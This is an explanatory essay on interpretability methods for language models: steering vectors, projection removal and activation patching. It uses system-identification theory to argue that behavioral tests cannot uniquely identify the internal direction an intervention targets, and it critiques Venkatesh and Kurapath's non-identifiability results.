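# Which internal direction does an intervention target? What behavioral tests can and cannot show

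## Background: changing a model's activations and interpreting the result

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text, computing many long lists of numbers along the way. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do. One of their main methods is intervention, in which they change some of the numbers partway through a run and compare the output with that of an ordinary run. If the change makes the model write more formally, for example, or refuse more requests, they often conclude that they have found the model's internal representation of formality or refusal.

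That conclusion is about the model's internals, but the evidence comes from its outputs, and many different internal changes can produce the same output. How strongly the evidence supports that conclusion depends on exactly what the researchers changed.

### From text to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a starting vector for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it. In roughly the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026):

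hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Δₗ(attention) + Δₗ(feed-forward)

Here hₗ is the vector at one token position after layer l. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared communication channel, in which every component takes its input from the sum and adds its result back. A change made at layer 16 therefore stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it, and attention can carry its effects to later positions.

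An activation is a vector, the model's internal state at one layer and one token position. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) experiments on two models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers, and each of its activations is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is a line through that space. Vectors that differ only in length, such as v and 3v, have the same direction.

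After the last layer, the model rescales the final activation and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This gives the logits, one score for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If token i has logit zᵢ, its probability is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A behavioral test examines only the logits, the generated text, or some score of that text.

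### Adding, removing and replacing

The simplest intervention is steering. The researcher picks a layer and adds a fixed vector v, the steering vector, to the activations there while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. To get v, researchers usually write pairs of inputs that differ in one concept, run the model on all of them, and average the differences between the activations:

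v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

For formality, xᵢ⁺ is a formal sentence and xᵢ⁻ a casual one. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, used pairs like "I need to go" and "I gotta go". Venkatesh and Kurapath built their formality vector from 50 pairs, at the middle layer of the model. Subtraction cancels what the two sentences share, such as the fact that somebody is leaving, and averaging reduces the effect of quirks in single pairs. Neither step removes a difference that recurs in every pair, and formal English differs from casual English in many ways at once, including having fewer contractions, longer words and more politeness, and appearing in different kinds of document.

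*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists other recipes, including one that uses a single pair, one that takes the first principal component of the differences (the direction along which they vary most), and one that works on individual attention heads. The researcher also chooses the strength, α. If v is the raw average, α = 1 moves an activation by the typical gap between the formal and the casual examples, and larger values move it further. Zeng and colleagues scaled their vectors to length one and raised α until the text or images became incoherent. The formula does not keep the edit at its natural scale, meaning the size of the change in the model's own activations between two ordinary inputs.

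A second intervention removes a direction by projection. Write v̂ for v scaled to length one. The product h·v̂ then measures how far the activation extends along the direction, and subtracting that much of v̂ leaves nothing along it:

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

Researchers use removal to complement steering. Steering tests whether more of v is enough to produce a behavior, and removal tests whether the behavior survives without it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) projects the direction out at all 80 layers of its model, because later layers can write the component back in after a removal at one layer. Removal sets the component to 0, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for an activation. If formal and casual texts both have a component of around 10 along v̂, then setting it to 0 puts the model in a state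 that ordinary text does not produce, rather than making the text neutral or casual.

Activation patching uses activations saved from another run instead of made-up values. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", where the answer should be "Rome", but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the result is about this difference. A patch from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would locate the language of the prompt and might show nothing about the landmark, which is the same in both prompts.

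Swapping the entire activation is whole-state patching. Subspace patching swaps only the part along chosen directions. For a single direction, and with A as the input that supplies the value, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a formula that amounts to this:

h′(B) = h(B) + [v̂·h(A) − v̂·h(B)] v̂

Patching along a direction v̂ replaces the component along v̂ of the model's activation on input B with the corresponding component from input A, and leaves everything perpendicular to v̂ unchanged. For example, if v̂ is a formality direction, one could run the model on a casual e-mail and replace only the formality component with that of a formal e-mail. Both parts of the patched activation come from real runs, but it is possible that no real input produces this combination.

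*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn which directions to patch so that the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Its score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs whose output matches the algorithm's prediction. DAS therefore selects directions by their effect on outputs, whereas researchers compute a mean-difference vector from examples of a concept and check its effect on outputs afterwards.

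### The usual inference

Suppose the formality vector works, and the e-mails come out stiffer as α goes up. The argument from there usually runs as follows.

1. Researchers built v from examples of formality.
2. Adding v changes the model's behavior as more formality would.
3. So v is the model's representation of formality.

In one case study in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a vector reliably shifts a model toward refusal or politeness, and the researchers write that the model "has a refusal variable". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that the experiment establishes a way to control the behavior, but that the claim about an internal variable needs further assumptions. They also reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the experiments behind them. That count depends a good deal on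 how strongly one interprets verbs like "encodes".

A linear probe, an older method than steering, is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a model's activations. It can succeed by using information that the model itself never uses. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, gives this as the reason for steering. It holds that anyone who wants to conclude that a model uses a direction to represent a concept has to show that the direction affects the outputs. That requirement seems right to me.

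Researchers usually go further and treat the effect on outputs as sufficient. For instance, *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) takes the success rate of steering as an indicator that its vectors correspond to functionally relevant internal directions. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) reason in *From Directions to Cones* that if a direction encodes truth, removing it should flip the model's answer about a true statement from "Yes" to "No". Other hypotheses also predict this flip.

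The first premise implies that v has some connection with the examples, and the second implies that the model does not simply ignore v. Together they look like correlation plus causation, which is normally a strong case, but both premises are about v as a whole, and a vector of 4,096 numbers has components. Makelov and colleagues separate two conditions for a patch along a direction to work. The direction must vary with the concept, and moving along it must be able to change the output. One vector can meet these conditions through two unrelated components. Venkatesh and Kurapath put the missing assumption in general terms: behavior singles out one direction, and the effect of steering reflects that direction's real role in the model's computation.

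### Two open questions

There is no doubt about which vector went in. The researcher computed v and can print every number in it. Two other things remain open:

- **The effective part:** which part of v caused the change in behavior?
- **The model's own use:** is that part a direction the model itself uses when the concept varies?

A toy version of the formality vector shows how these can differ. Suppose activations had only three coordinates, and the formal sentences averaged 3 higher than the casual ones on the first coordinate, 1 higher on the second, and the same on the third. Then v = (3, 1, 0). We measure formality as the logit of "Regards" minus the logit of "Cheers" at the end of an e-mail. Suppose this gap grows by 5 for every unit of the second coordinate and does not depend on the first.

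Adding v at α = 2 widens the gap by 10. Adding (0, 1, 0) or (−7, 1, 0) at the same strength also widens it by 10, while adding (3, 0, 0) leaves it unchanged. So v's effect on the gap comes entirely from its second coordinate, which makes up a tenth of the vector's squared length. Someone who adds only v and looks only at the sign-offs can't discover this. Real vectors can be about this lopsided. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) isolated a component with 15.4% of a steering vector's squared length that kept 96.3% of the effect they were measuring.

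Suppose the researcher knows that the effective part is the second coordinate. That coordinate must have moved in the example pairs, since v is the average movement there, but the reason it moved is still unknown. Perhaps it rises whenever a text turns formal, in contracts and condolence letters as much as in "I need to go", and the later layers turn the rise into formal word choice. If so, holding the coordinate fixed would make the model's replies lose their formality. In that case the model uses the direction, by which we mean that its activations move along the direction when the concept varies in ordinary text, and its later computation depends on that movement.

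Alternatively, the second coordinate might track only slang spellings such as "gotta". It would then be the same for a solemn letter and a breezy note with perfect spelling. The third coordinate would represent formality, but it happened not to vary across the short example sentences. Adding v would still widen the gap by 10. The steering experiment and the experiment that isolates the effective part would both give the same results in either case.

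So identifying the effective part of v doesn't establish what the model itself uses for formality when nobody edits its activations. Conversely, a researcher might learn from ordinary text and some well-chosen patches that the model relies on the third coordinate for formality. This would not explain why adding v worked, because v has no component along the third coordinate.

Zeng and colleagues built a formality vector from sentences alone, then added it while the same model was generating images. The clothing and interior design in the images changed with it. This counts against the slang-spelling explanation, since a picture of a suit contains no contractions, although they judged the images by eye and tested only one model. The result does not settle which part of the vector produces the effect, because one component might act on the e-mails and a different one on the suits.

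Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined more directly how the model itself uses such directions. They built vectors for 171 emotion words from stories written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because content unrelated to emotion also moved the activations along these vectors, they projected out the main components of variation in emotionally neutral text. Besides steering, they checked which ordinary documents produced high values along each vector. They also varied a single number in a fixed sentence, such as the dose of a painkiller the user reports having taken, and found that the activations moved along the emotion vectors as the number changed. These checks test whether the model's activations move along a direction without steering, but they cannot identify which part of a vector produces the effects of steering.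 The researchers expect that some confounds from the stories remain in the vectors.

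## Identifiability, and how system identification handles it

Economists, control engineers and biologists faced this problem decades before anyone steered a language model. They often found that several different accounts of what happened inside a system fitted their measurements of its behavior equally well. A quantity is identifiable if the stated measurements and assumptions determine it uniquely. System identification, the branch of engineering that builds models of a system from records of its inputs and outputs, has a well-developed theory of identifiability, and much of that theory applies to steering vectors.

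### The statistical definition

Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, considered models in which a finite list of parameters, θ, determines the probability of every possible observation. Two values of θ are observationally equivalent if they give every possible observation the same probability. A value is identifiable if no other value is observationally equivalent to it.

Suppose a scale can only weigh two parcels together, with some random error. Parcels of 2 kg and 3 kg give the same distribution of readings as parcels of 1 kg and 4 kg. A million readings would give the total very accurately, but 1 kg and 2 kg would remain equally good guesses for the first parcel. The total is identifiable even though the separate weights are not. In the economics dictionary entry *identification*, Dufour and Hsiao (2008) state the general rule that a function of θ is identifiable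 if all observationally equivalent values of θ give it the same value.

Rothenberg also gave a test for local identifiability, which means that no equivalent value of θ lies nearby. The test uses the information matrix, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the data respond to small changes in the parameters, including combined changes. Rothenberg proved, under weak regularity conditions, that θ is locally identifiable exactly when this matrix is nonsingular, meaning that it has an inverse. The matrix for the parcels is singular because moving 100 g from one parcel to the other changes no probability. A locally identifiable value may still have an equivalent further away. If the readings depended only on θ², for example, 2 and −2 would be equivalent, although each would be locally identifiable.

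### Equivalence depends on four choices

Venkatesh and Kurapath apply the definition to steering. Let F be everything the model computes between the steered layer and the logits. Two vectors v and v′ are then observationally equivalent if

F(h(x) + αv) = F(h(x) + αv′) for all prompts x and all strengths α

Few experiments come close to meeting this strict standard. In practice, whether two vectors count as equivalent depends on the researcher's measurements, inputs, interventions, and assumptions.

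The toy formality vector from the previous section can illustrate all four. In that example, v = (3, 1, 0) and its effective part w = (0, 1, 0) both widened the gap between the logits of "Regards" and "Cheers" by 5 per unit of α. Suppose they do this by raising the logit of "Regards". Add a third sign-off, "Bye", whose logit falls by 1 for each unit of the first coordinate. The unsteered logits at the end of some e-mail are 0 for "Regards", 4 for "Cheers" and 1 for "Bye", and the model always writes the token with the highest logit.

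| | "Regards" | "Cheers" | "Bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| steering with v | 5α | 4 | 1 − 3α |
| steering with w | 5α | 4 | 1 |

At every positive strength the two vectors produce the same text: "Cheers" while α is below 0.8, "Regards" once it is above. No score of that text can separate them. Each of the following changes does:

- The researcher reads the logits instead of the text. At α = 1, "Bye" stands at −2 with v and at 1 with w.
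- The researcher tries another input, such as a note to a child, with unsteered logits of 0, 1 and 4. At α = 0.7 the model signs off with "Regards" under v and "Bye" under w.
- The researcher steers backwards. At α = −2 on the original e-mail, the model writes "Bye" under v and "Cheers" under w.
- The researcher has grounds to assume that the right vector has only one nonzero coordinate. That excludes v without any further measurement.

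So the statement "these two vectors are equivalent" is incomplete until we specify the four choices. Joshi and colleagues make the same point with two iron filings, one magnetized. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but testing them with a magnet does.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's results show how much the choice of measurement can matter. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the second of their two models, they compared steering with the formality vector v to steering with v plus a random vector at right angles to it. A classifier's formality scores for the resulting texts differed by only about 0.15 standard deviations on average. In another test, the logits under the two vectors were 40.93 apart, almost as far as the 43.73 between steering with v and not steering at all.

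The two numbers can't be compared directly because they describe different pairs of vectors. The added vector had length one in the text test and the same length as v in the logit test. The distance of 40.93 still means that the pair in the logit test is not equivalent under the definition above, which requires equal logits.

### A hidden state has no preferred coordinates

The standard model in system identification is the linear state-space model:

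x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)
y(t) = Cx(t)

Here u(t) is the input at time t, such as the voltage on a motor, and y(t) is the measured output, such as the motor's speed. The internal state x(t) is a list of n numbers. The matrix A carries the state from one step to the next, B feeds the input into the state, and C turns the state into the output. The engineer has records of only u and y. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) treats the state as an abstract quantity that by definition "cannot be directly measured".

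Take any invertible matrix T and describe the same system by the state x′ = Tx. Substituting x = T⁻¹x′ gives

x′(t+1) = (TAT⁻¹)x′(t) + (TB)u(t)
y(t) = (CT⁻¹)x′(t)

These equations have the same form as before, with the matrices (TAT⁻¹, TB, CT⁻¹) in place of (A, B, C). If the new system starts from Tx(0), it gives the same outputs as the original for every input. One can check this by sending a single pulse into each system at rest. The output k + 1 steps later is CAᵏB in the original system. In the new one it is CT⁻¹(TAT⁻¹)ᵏTB, which equals CAᵏB because every T⁻¹ cancels with a T.

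With a single input, B is a single column that gives the direction in which the input pushes the state, so it plays the same role as a steering vector. A suitable T can turn this column into any other nonzero vector without changing the outputs, so no amount of input–output data can determine the direction. Kalman proved the corresponding equivalence in continuous time.

### States that never reach the output

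A state can also have parts that the output does not depend on at all. Here is a system with two states:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + u(t)
x₂(t+1) = x₁(t) + 0.8x₂(t)
y(t) = x₁(t)

The first state affects the second but not vice versa, and the output includes only the first. The table shows two runs after a pulse u(0) = 1. Both start with x₁ = 0, but x₂ starts at 0 in one and at 100 in the other.

| t | Output y, both runs | x₂, starting at 0 | x₂, starting at 100 |
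|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 65 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 52.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1.29 | 42.25 |

The outputs agree at every step. They would also agree if the second equation were x₂(t+1) = −3x₁(t) + 1.2x₂(t). The hidden state x₂ could then grow without limit while the output died away. The output does not constrain the second equation, and a one-state model without x₂ fits just as well.

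In general, the unobservable subspace is the set of states x for which

Cx = 0, CAx = 0, …, CAⁿ⁻¹x = 0

If the system starts in such a state and receives no input, it outputs zero at every step. For a state with n numbers, higher powers of A add no new conditions. In the example, C = (1, 0) and CA = (0.5, 0), so both conditions reduce to x₁ = 0, and the unobservable subspace is the x₂ axis. Adding any multiple of (0, 1) to the state does not change any later output.

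It is easy to spot here because it lies along a coordinate. Changing coordinates with x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ and x₂′ = x₂ turns the system into

x₁′(t+1) = 1.5x₁′(t) − 0.7x₂′(t) + u(t)
x₂′(t+1) = x₁′(t) − 0.2x₂′(t)
y(t) = x₁′(t) − x₂′(t)

Now both coordinates affect the output y, but raising both by the same amount has no effect on current or future y, so the unobservable direction is (1, 1). Someone who tested the coordinates one at a time would wrongly conclude that the output depends on the entire state.

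Kalman combined this idea with its input-side counterpart, controllability. A part of the state is controllable if inputs can move it, and observable if it affects the outputs. The Kalman decomposition uses coordinates that split the state into four parts: controllable and observable, controllable only, observable only, and neither. Kalman's example is a circuit with a coil and a capacitor of matched values. The applied voltage moves only the sum of the circuit's two state variables, while the state affects the measured current only through their difference. If the circuit starts at rest, the current is therefore proportional to the voltage, as in a resistor.

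The main result of the paper is that input–output records determine only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable, and determine it only up to the choice of T. Engineers therefore face two separate ambiguities. Some of the state may leave no trace in the records, and the part that does leave one has no preferred coordinates. Kalman also pointed out that Edward Moore had found a similar result for finite machines, which are not linear: among the machines that no experiment can tell apart from a given one, there is a unique smallest, apart from the naming of its states. (This requires that inputs can take the machine from any state to any other.)

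### Structural and practical identifiability

Engineers and biologists usually know something about the form of their equations, and this rules out many choices of T. Bellman and Åström (1970), in *On Structural Identifiability*, asked how far input–output measurements can reveal a system's internal structure once its form is given. They paid particular attention to compartmental models, which describe how a substance moves between parts of a system. In a simple one, a doctor injects a drug into the blood, and the drug moves between blood (x₁) and tissue (x₂):

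x₁(t+1) = ax₁(t) + bx₂(t) + u(t)
x₂(t+1) = cx₁(t) + dx₂(t)
y(t) = x₁(t)

The injection goes only into the blood, and the doctor samples only the blood. A change of coordinates that preserves both facts can only rescale x₂, which leaves one of the four free numbers in T. If b = 0.1 and c = 0.2, doubling the numbers for the tissue gives b = 0.05 and c = 0.4 without changing the blood samples. The product bc is identifiable, but b and c individually are not. A separate measurement of c would also determine b. Under the test in *On Structural Identification* (Travis and Haddock, 1981), the parameters of a completely controllable and observable system are identifiable if and only if no such change of coordinates leads to another system.

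Structural identifiability assumes unlimited data without noise. Practical identifiability is about the data a researcher actually has. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, call a model practically identifiable from a data set if every parameter has a confidence interval of finite size. They recommend computing the intervals from the profile likelihood:

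PL(pᵢ) = minimum of χ²(p) over all parameters except pᵢ

Here χ² measures the misfit between model and data. The researcher fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and plots the lowest χ² for each value. The parameter's confidence interval contains the values whose lowest χ² is within a set threshold of the overall minimum.

In the drug model with c unknown, the profile of b is flat. Fixing b at 0.05 gives a best fit with c = 0.4, and fixing it at 0.2 gives an equally good fit with c = 0.1. A flat profile indicates structural non-identifiability, and more blood samples would leave it flat. If c is known but the doctor stops sampling before much of the drug has returned from the tissue, the samples may rule out large values of b but not very small ones, so the profile rises on only one side. Later samples would make it rise on the other side too.

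A common shortcut for computing confidence intervals uses the information matrix, which amounts to fitting a parabola to the log-likelihood around the best estimate. Wieland and colleagues show that this can give a finite interval even when the actual profile likelihood levels off on one side without reaching the threshold.

Many biological models fall between the clear cases. Researchers call a model sloppy when its fit is far more sensitive to some combinations of parameters than to others. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) describes models whose sensitivity-matrix eigenvalues span a factor of more than a million. Sensitivity scales with the square root of the eigenvalue, so the fit is over a thousand times more sensitive to some combinations than to others. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall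 and colleagues recall from their earlier work on cell signaling that a model can make well-constrained predictions even when its individual parameters are very poorly constrained.

Sloppiness is very common. According to *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models* (2014), 16 of 17 models in one survey had this kind of spectrum. According to the same paper, some researchers wrongly conclude from such a spectrum that the parameters cannot be identified. An eigenvalue a million times smaller than the largest is still not zero, and enough good data can determine the corresponding parameter combination. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) also distinguishes sloppiness from non-identifiability.

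Two steering vectors with similar text scores on 100 prompts may have exactly the same effect on the logits, or they may have different effects that the score is too noisy and coarse to detect. More prompts or a finer measurement would help distinguish the vectors only in the second case. We can't tell which case applies from a small difference in scores alone.

### Changing the coordinates of a layer

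The symmetry of the state-space model has a direct counterpart in neural networks. Suppose a layer receives the activation h, multiplies it by weights W, adds a bias b, and applies a function σ to each number in the result. Venkatesh and Kurapath show what happens if every activation h becomes Th and the weights become WT⁻¹. Steering with v in the original network and with Tv in the new one gives

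σ(WT⁻¹(Th + αTv) + b) = σ(W(h + αv) + b)

The next layer receives the same numbers either way, so the outputs are identical. As with B in the state-space model, T can turn v into any nonzero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath treat this separately from their main result, which concerns parts of a vector that don't affect the outputs of one fixed model. With T, the weights have to change along with the vector.

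The final layer of a language model is a real example. Its matrix W turns the last activation into logits, just as C turns the state into the output. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed how to recover WG from a model's logits alone, where G is an unknown square matrix. They also proved that nobody can recover W itself from the logits if the model is a transformer with residual connections.

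### Where the parallel breaks down

Unlike the layer in that derivation, a transformer normalizes its activations before each attention and feed-forward part. Many current models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, use RMSNorm, which divides the activation by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. Suppose T doubles the first of two coordinates. The root mean square of (3, 4) then grows by a factor of 1.44, while that of (0, 4) does not change. Because this factor varies with the input, a fixed T⁻¹ in the next weights can't correct for it.

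Rotations keep the root mean square the same, but they mix coordinates that have different gains. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, worked out which rotations and reflections are still allowed when the gains stay in place. If the gains distinguish every pair of coordinates, there remain only signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this gives a special role to the direction in which all coordinates are equal. In Sweeney's theorem, LayerNorm permits only reordering the coordinates and flipping all their signs together.

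Sweeney tested this on real models. Permitted changes of coordinates altered the logits of seven models by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. In GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, flipping the signs of individual coordinates altered the logits by 105.8. In the small model TinyLlama, steering vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal kept their effects to within 0.00003 when Sweeney transformed them along with the model. However, the ten largest coordinates of each vector were almost never the same ten as before.

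Nonlinear elementwise functions inside a network can similarly make its outputs more informative about its internals. Sweeney cites a 1992 proof by Sussmann that the input–output behavior of a tanh network with one hidden layer determines its weights up to reordering the hidden units and flipping their signs, as long as no hidden unit is redundant. In a linear network, by contrast, one could insert any invertible T and its inverse between the layers without changing the outputs.

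These restrictions hold only if the network keeps its form, much as the drug model had to keep the injection in the blood. In an RMSNorm model, folding the gains into the neighboring weights makes all rotations available again. Some facts about steering vectors would still hold, such as the angle between two of them, which rotations and signed permutations preserve but a general T does not. Sweeney's theorem covers changes of coordinates that pass through each layer in a prescribed way, and it does not rule out every other set of weights with the same outputs.

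A more basic difference is that Kalman's engineer can't measure the state, while someone with an open model can read every weight and activation. Fixing the weights also fixes the coordinates, so no unknown T affects the choice of which vector to add. The researcher can also compute how later layers respond to a change instead of inferring it from generated text. Researchers who rely only on a behavioral test don't use this access. However, reading the weights and activations still doesn't establish whether the model itself uses a direction.

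The idea of an unobservable subspace is harder to apply to a neural network. In a linear system, adding a vector from that subspace never changes the output, whatever the vector's size or the system's starting state. In a network, whether adding a vector changes the output can depend on both. Suppose an output equals the activation h when h is positive and 0 otherwise. At h = −2, adding 1 changes nothing, while adding 3 raises the output to 1. At h = 2, even the smallest change to h changes the output. So anyone who claims that a direction has no effect on a language model's output has to specify the inputs and steering strengths for which this holds.

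## Null directions: parts of a vector that outputs do not register

Venkatesh and Kurapath's main result applies the idea of an unobservable subspace to steering. To keep the problem manageable, they consider only very small changes, for which a smooth network behaves almost like a linear system.

### The proposition and its proof

Let h be the activation at the steered layer and o the list of logits. The Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives of o with respect to h. It has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every coordinate of the activation, and each entry gives the rate at which one logit changes as one coordinate grows. For small α, steering with v gives

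o ≈ o₀ + αJv

where o₀ is the list of unsteered logits. Now take a null direction, a vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect on every logit. So does v + βv₀ for any number β. This gives infinitely many vectors, which point in different directions unless v is itself a multiple of v₀. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that the effects of a steering vector cannot identify it without further assumptions.

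Their proposition has three assumptions:

- The map from activations to logits is differentiable almost everywhere, so that J exists.
- The prompts are varied enough for different levels of a trait, such as formality, to produce distinguishable activations.
- J has rank at least 1, which means that at least some changes to the activation affect the logits.

None of these assumptions guarantees that a null direction exists. If activations have d coordinates, the null directions form a null space of dimension d − rank(J). The proof therefore needs the rank to be below d, but the third assumption only ensures that it is above zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge in their appendix that the argument works whenever the null space has at least one dimension. Whether a real model meets that condition has to be tested empirically.

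The result also covers only first-order effects. Suppose a logit equals h₁ + 0.1h₃², and the current activation has h₃ = 0. The derivative along the third coordinate is zero. Adding 0.1 to that coordinate changes the logit by 0.001, but adding 3 changes it by 0.9. Venkatesh and Kurapath give the error as order α² and leave the exact nonlinear case to future work.

### Equivalent when added, different when removed or read

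The proposition is about adding vectors. Two vectors that are equivalent in this sense can still behave differently in other uses.

Suppose activations have three coordinates. The logit of "Regards" equals the first, the logit of "Cheers" equals the second, and neither depends on the third:

J = [1 0 0; 0 1 0]

The third axis is a null direction. Let v = (1, 0, 0) and v₀ = (0, 0, 1), so that v′ = v + v₀ = (1, 0, 1). The table compares v and v′ on a formal e-mail with activation (4, 3, −4) and a casual one with activation (1, 3, 5). Each pair of logits lists the one for "Regards" first.

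| | Formal e-mail | Casual e-mail |
|---|---|---|
| Logits without an edit | 4, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Logits after adding 3v | 7, 3 | 4, 3 |
| Logits after adding 3v′ | 7, 3 | 4, 3 |
| Logits after removing v | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Logits after removing v′ | 4, 3 | −2, 3 |
| Reading along v (h·v) | 4 | 1 |
| Reading along v′ (h·v′) | 0 | 6 |

Adding v or v′ changes the casual e-mail's sign-off from "Cheers" to "Regards", and both give the same logits. Because this toy network is linear, the logits would match at every strength and on every input. Removing v from the formal e-mail changes its sign-off to "Cheers", but removing v′ has no effect.

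The difference arises because removal first measures how far the activation extends along the vector, and this measurement includes the null part. For a v₀ at right angles to v, removing v + v₀ lowers the logits by

[(h·v + h·v₀) / (|v|² + |v₀|²)] Jv

while removing v lowers them by [(h·v) / |v|²] Jv. The logits move along the same line in both cases, but by different amounts. For the formal e-mail, h·v and h·v₀ are 4 and −4, which cancel. Subspace patching also measures a component before replacing it, so it can separate v from v′ too.

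Researchers also use vectors to detect a concept in ordinary activations, as Sofroniew and colleagues did when they looked for documents with high values along their emotion vectors. Here, the formal e-mail has a higher value than the casual one along v but a lower value along v′. Someone who chose v′ because it steers well would therefore have a formality detector that rates the casual e-mail as more formal.

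An earlier version of the paper, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, concluded that non-identifiability undermines the monitoring of deployed systems for drift. The example supports only the narrower claim that success at steering doesn't validate a detector. A researcher can still compare v and v′ as detectors on labeled e-mails, and that comparison would favor v.

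### The experiments

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits in their Llama and Qwen models: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They built each vector the same way as the formality vector, from 50 prompt pairs. Pre-trained classifiers scored the generated texts from 0 to 1.

They compared two vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They counted vectors as behaviorally equivalent if d was between −0.2 and 0.2, a range statisticians conventionally call negligible.

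In their first test, they drew random vectors of length one at right angles to v. On 100 new prompts, they compared steering with v alone to steering with v plus a random vector. They used ten random vectors for each trait and model, and 50 in a further test. They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations from the same pairs, a vector computed by a different method. The table gives the absolute value of d. The first two rows show averages over the random vectors.

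| Comparison with v | Smallest d | Largest d | Above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v plus a random vector (10 vectors) | 0.059 | 0.186 | 0 of 10 trait–model combinations |
| v plus a random vector (50 vectors) | 0.080 | 0.291 | 3 of 10 |
| First principal component | 0.005 | 0.252 | 2 of 10 |

They also varied the strength from 0 to 3 and found that the score curves for v and for v plus a random vector nearly overlapped.

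The vector tested was v plus a random vector, and it still contained all of v. The earlier version described such results as random perturbations achieving "95–100% of the original steering efficacy", which could give the impression that random vectors steer almost as well as v. These tests do not show whether vectors at right angles to v can steer on their own.

A small part shared by some of the vectors might explain the two recipes' similar scores, although this comparison looks like stronger evidence because the cosines between the recipes' vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, and −1 opposite directions.) A cosine of 0.3 is a large overlap in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size. It means that 9% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Gao and colleagues'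 component was not much larger and kept nearly all of the effect.

The cosine of −0.54 is for the sentiment vectors in Llama, where d was 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath treat this as their most striking case, since two vectors in nearly opposite directions had almost the same effect. But d compares the two sets of steered texts with each other, and it would be just as small if neither vector had changed the sentiment. A principal component also has no preferred sign, so the recipe could just as well have returned the reversed vector. If the original vector makes texts more positive, the reversed one should make them more negative, so they can't both match v. Comparing texts steered by each of the three vectors with unsteered texts would show whether there was any effect to match.

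Venkatesh and Kurapath repeated the random-vector test in three prompt environments and concluded that the equivalence persists across them. But some of the differences were near 0.7, more than three times their threshold of 0.2, for traits that had scored only 0.09 to 0.19 in the first test. Either those differences are real and the vectors are not equivalent on those prompts, or they are noise and the test is too noisy to establish equivalence. The earlier version, which scored texts by their wording instead of with classifiers, had found values from 0.21 to 0.63 in 24 combinations of model, trait and environment, all above the later version's threshold.

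### Does a real Jacobian have null directions?

Venkatesh and Kurapath write that a typical vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and a typical activation has about 4,000 coordinates. For v₀ to be a null direction, its 4,000 coordinates must satisfy 50,000 equations, one for each logit. Unless the equations are heavily redundant, the only solution is v₀ = 0.

They reply that the effective rank of J is much lower than d, where effective rank means the number of singular values above a small fraction of the largest, such as one ten-thousandth. The singular values are the factors by which J stretches or shrinks a particular set of perpendicular directions. A direction with a tiny but nonzero singular value is nearly null, but a long enough step along it still has a large first-order effect on the logits. This is again the difference between structural and practical identifiability, because measurements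 of first-order effects completely miss part of v only if that part lies along an exact null direction.
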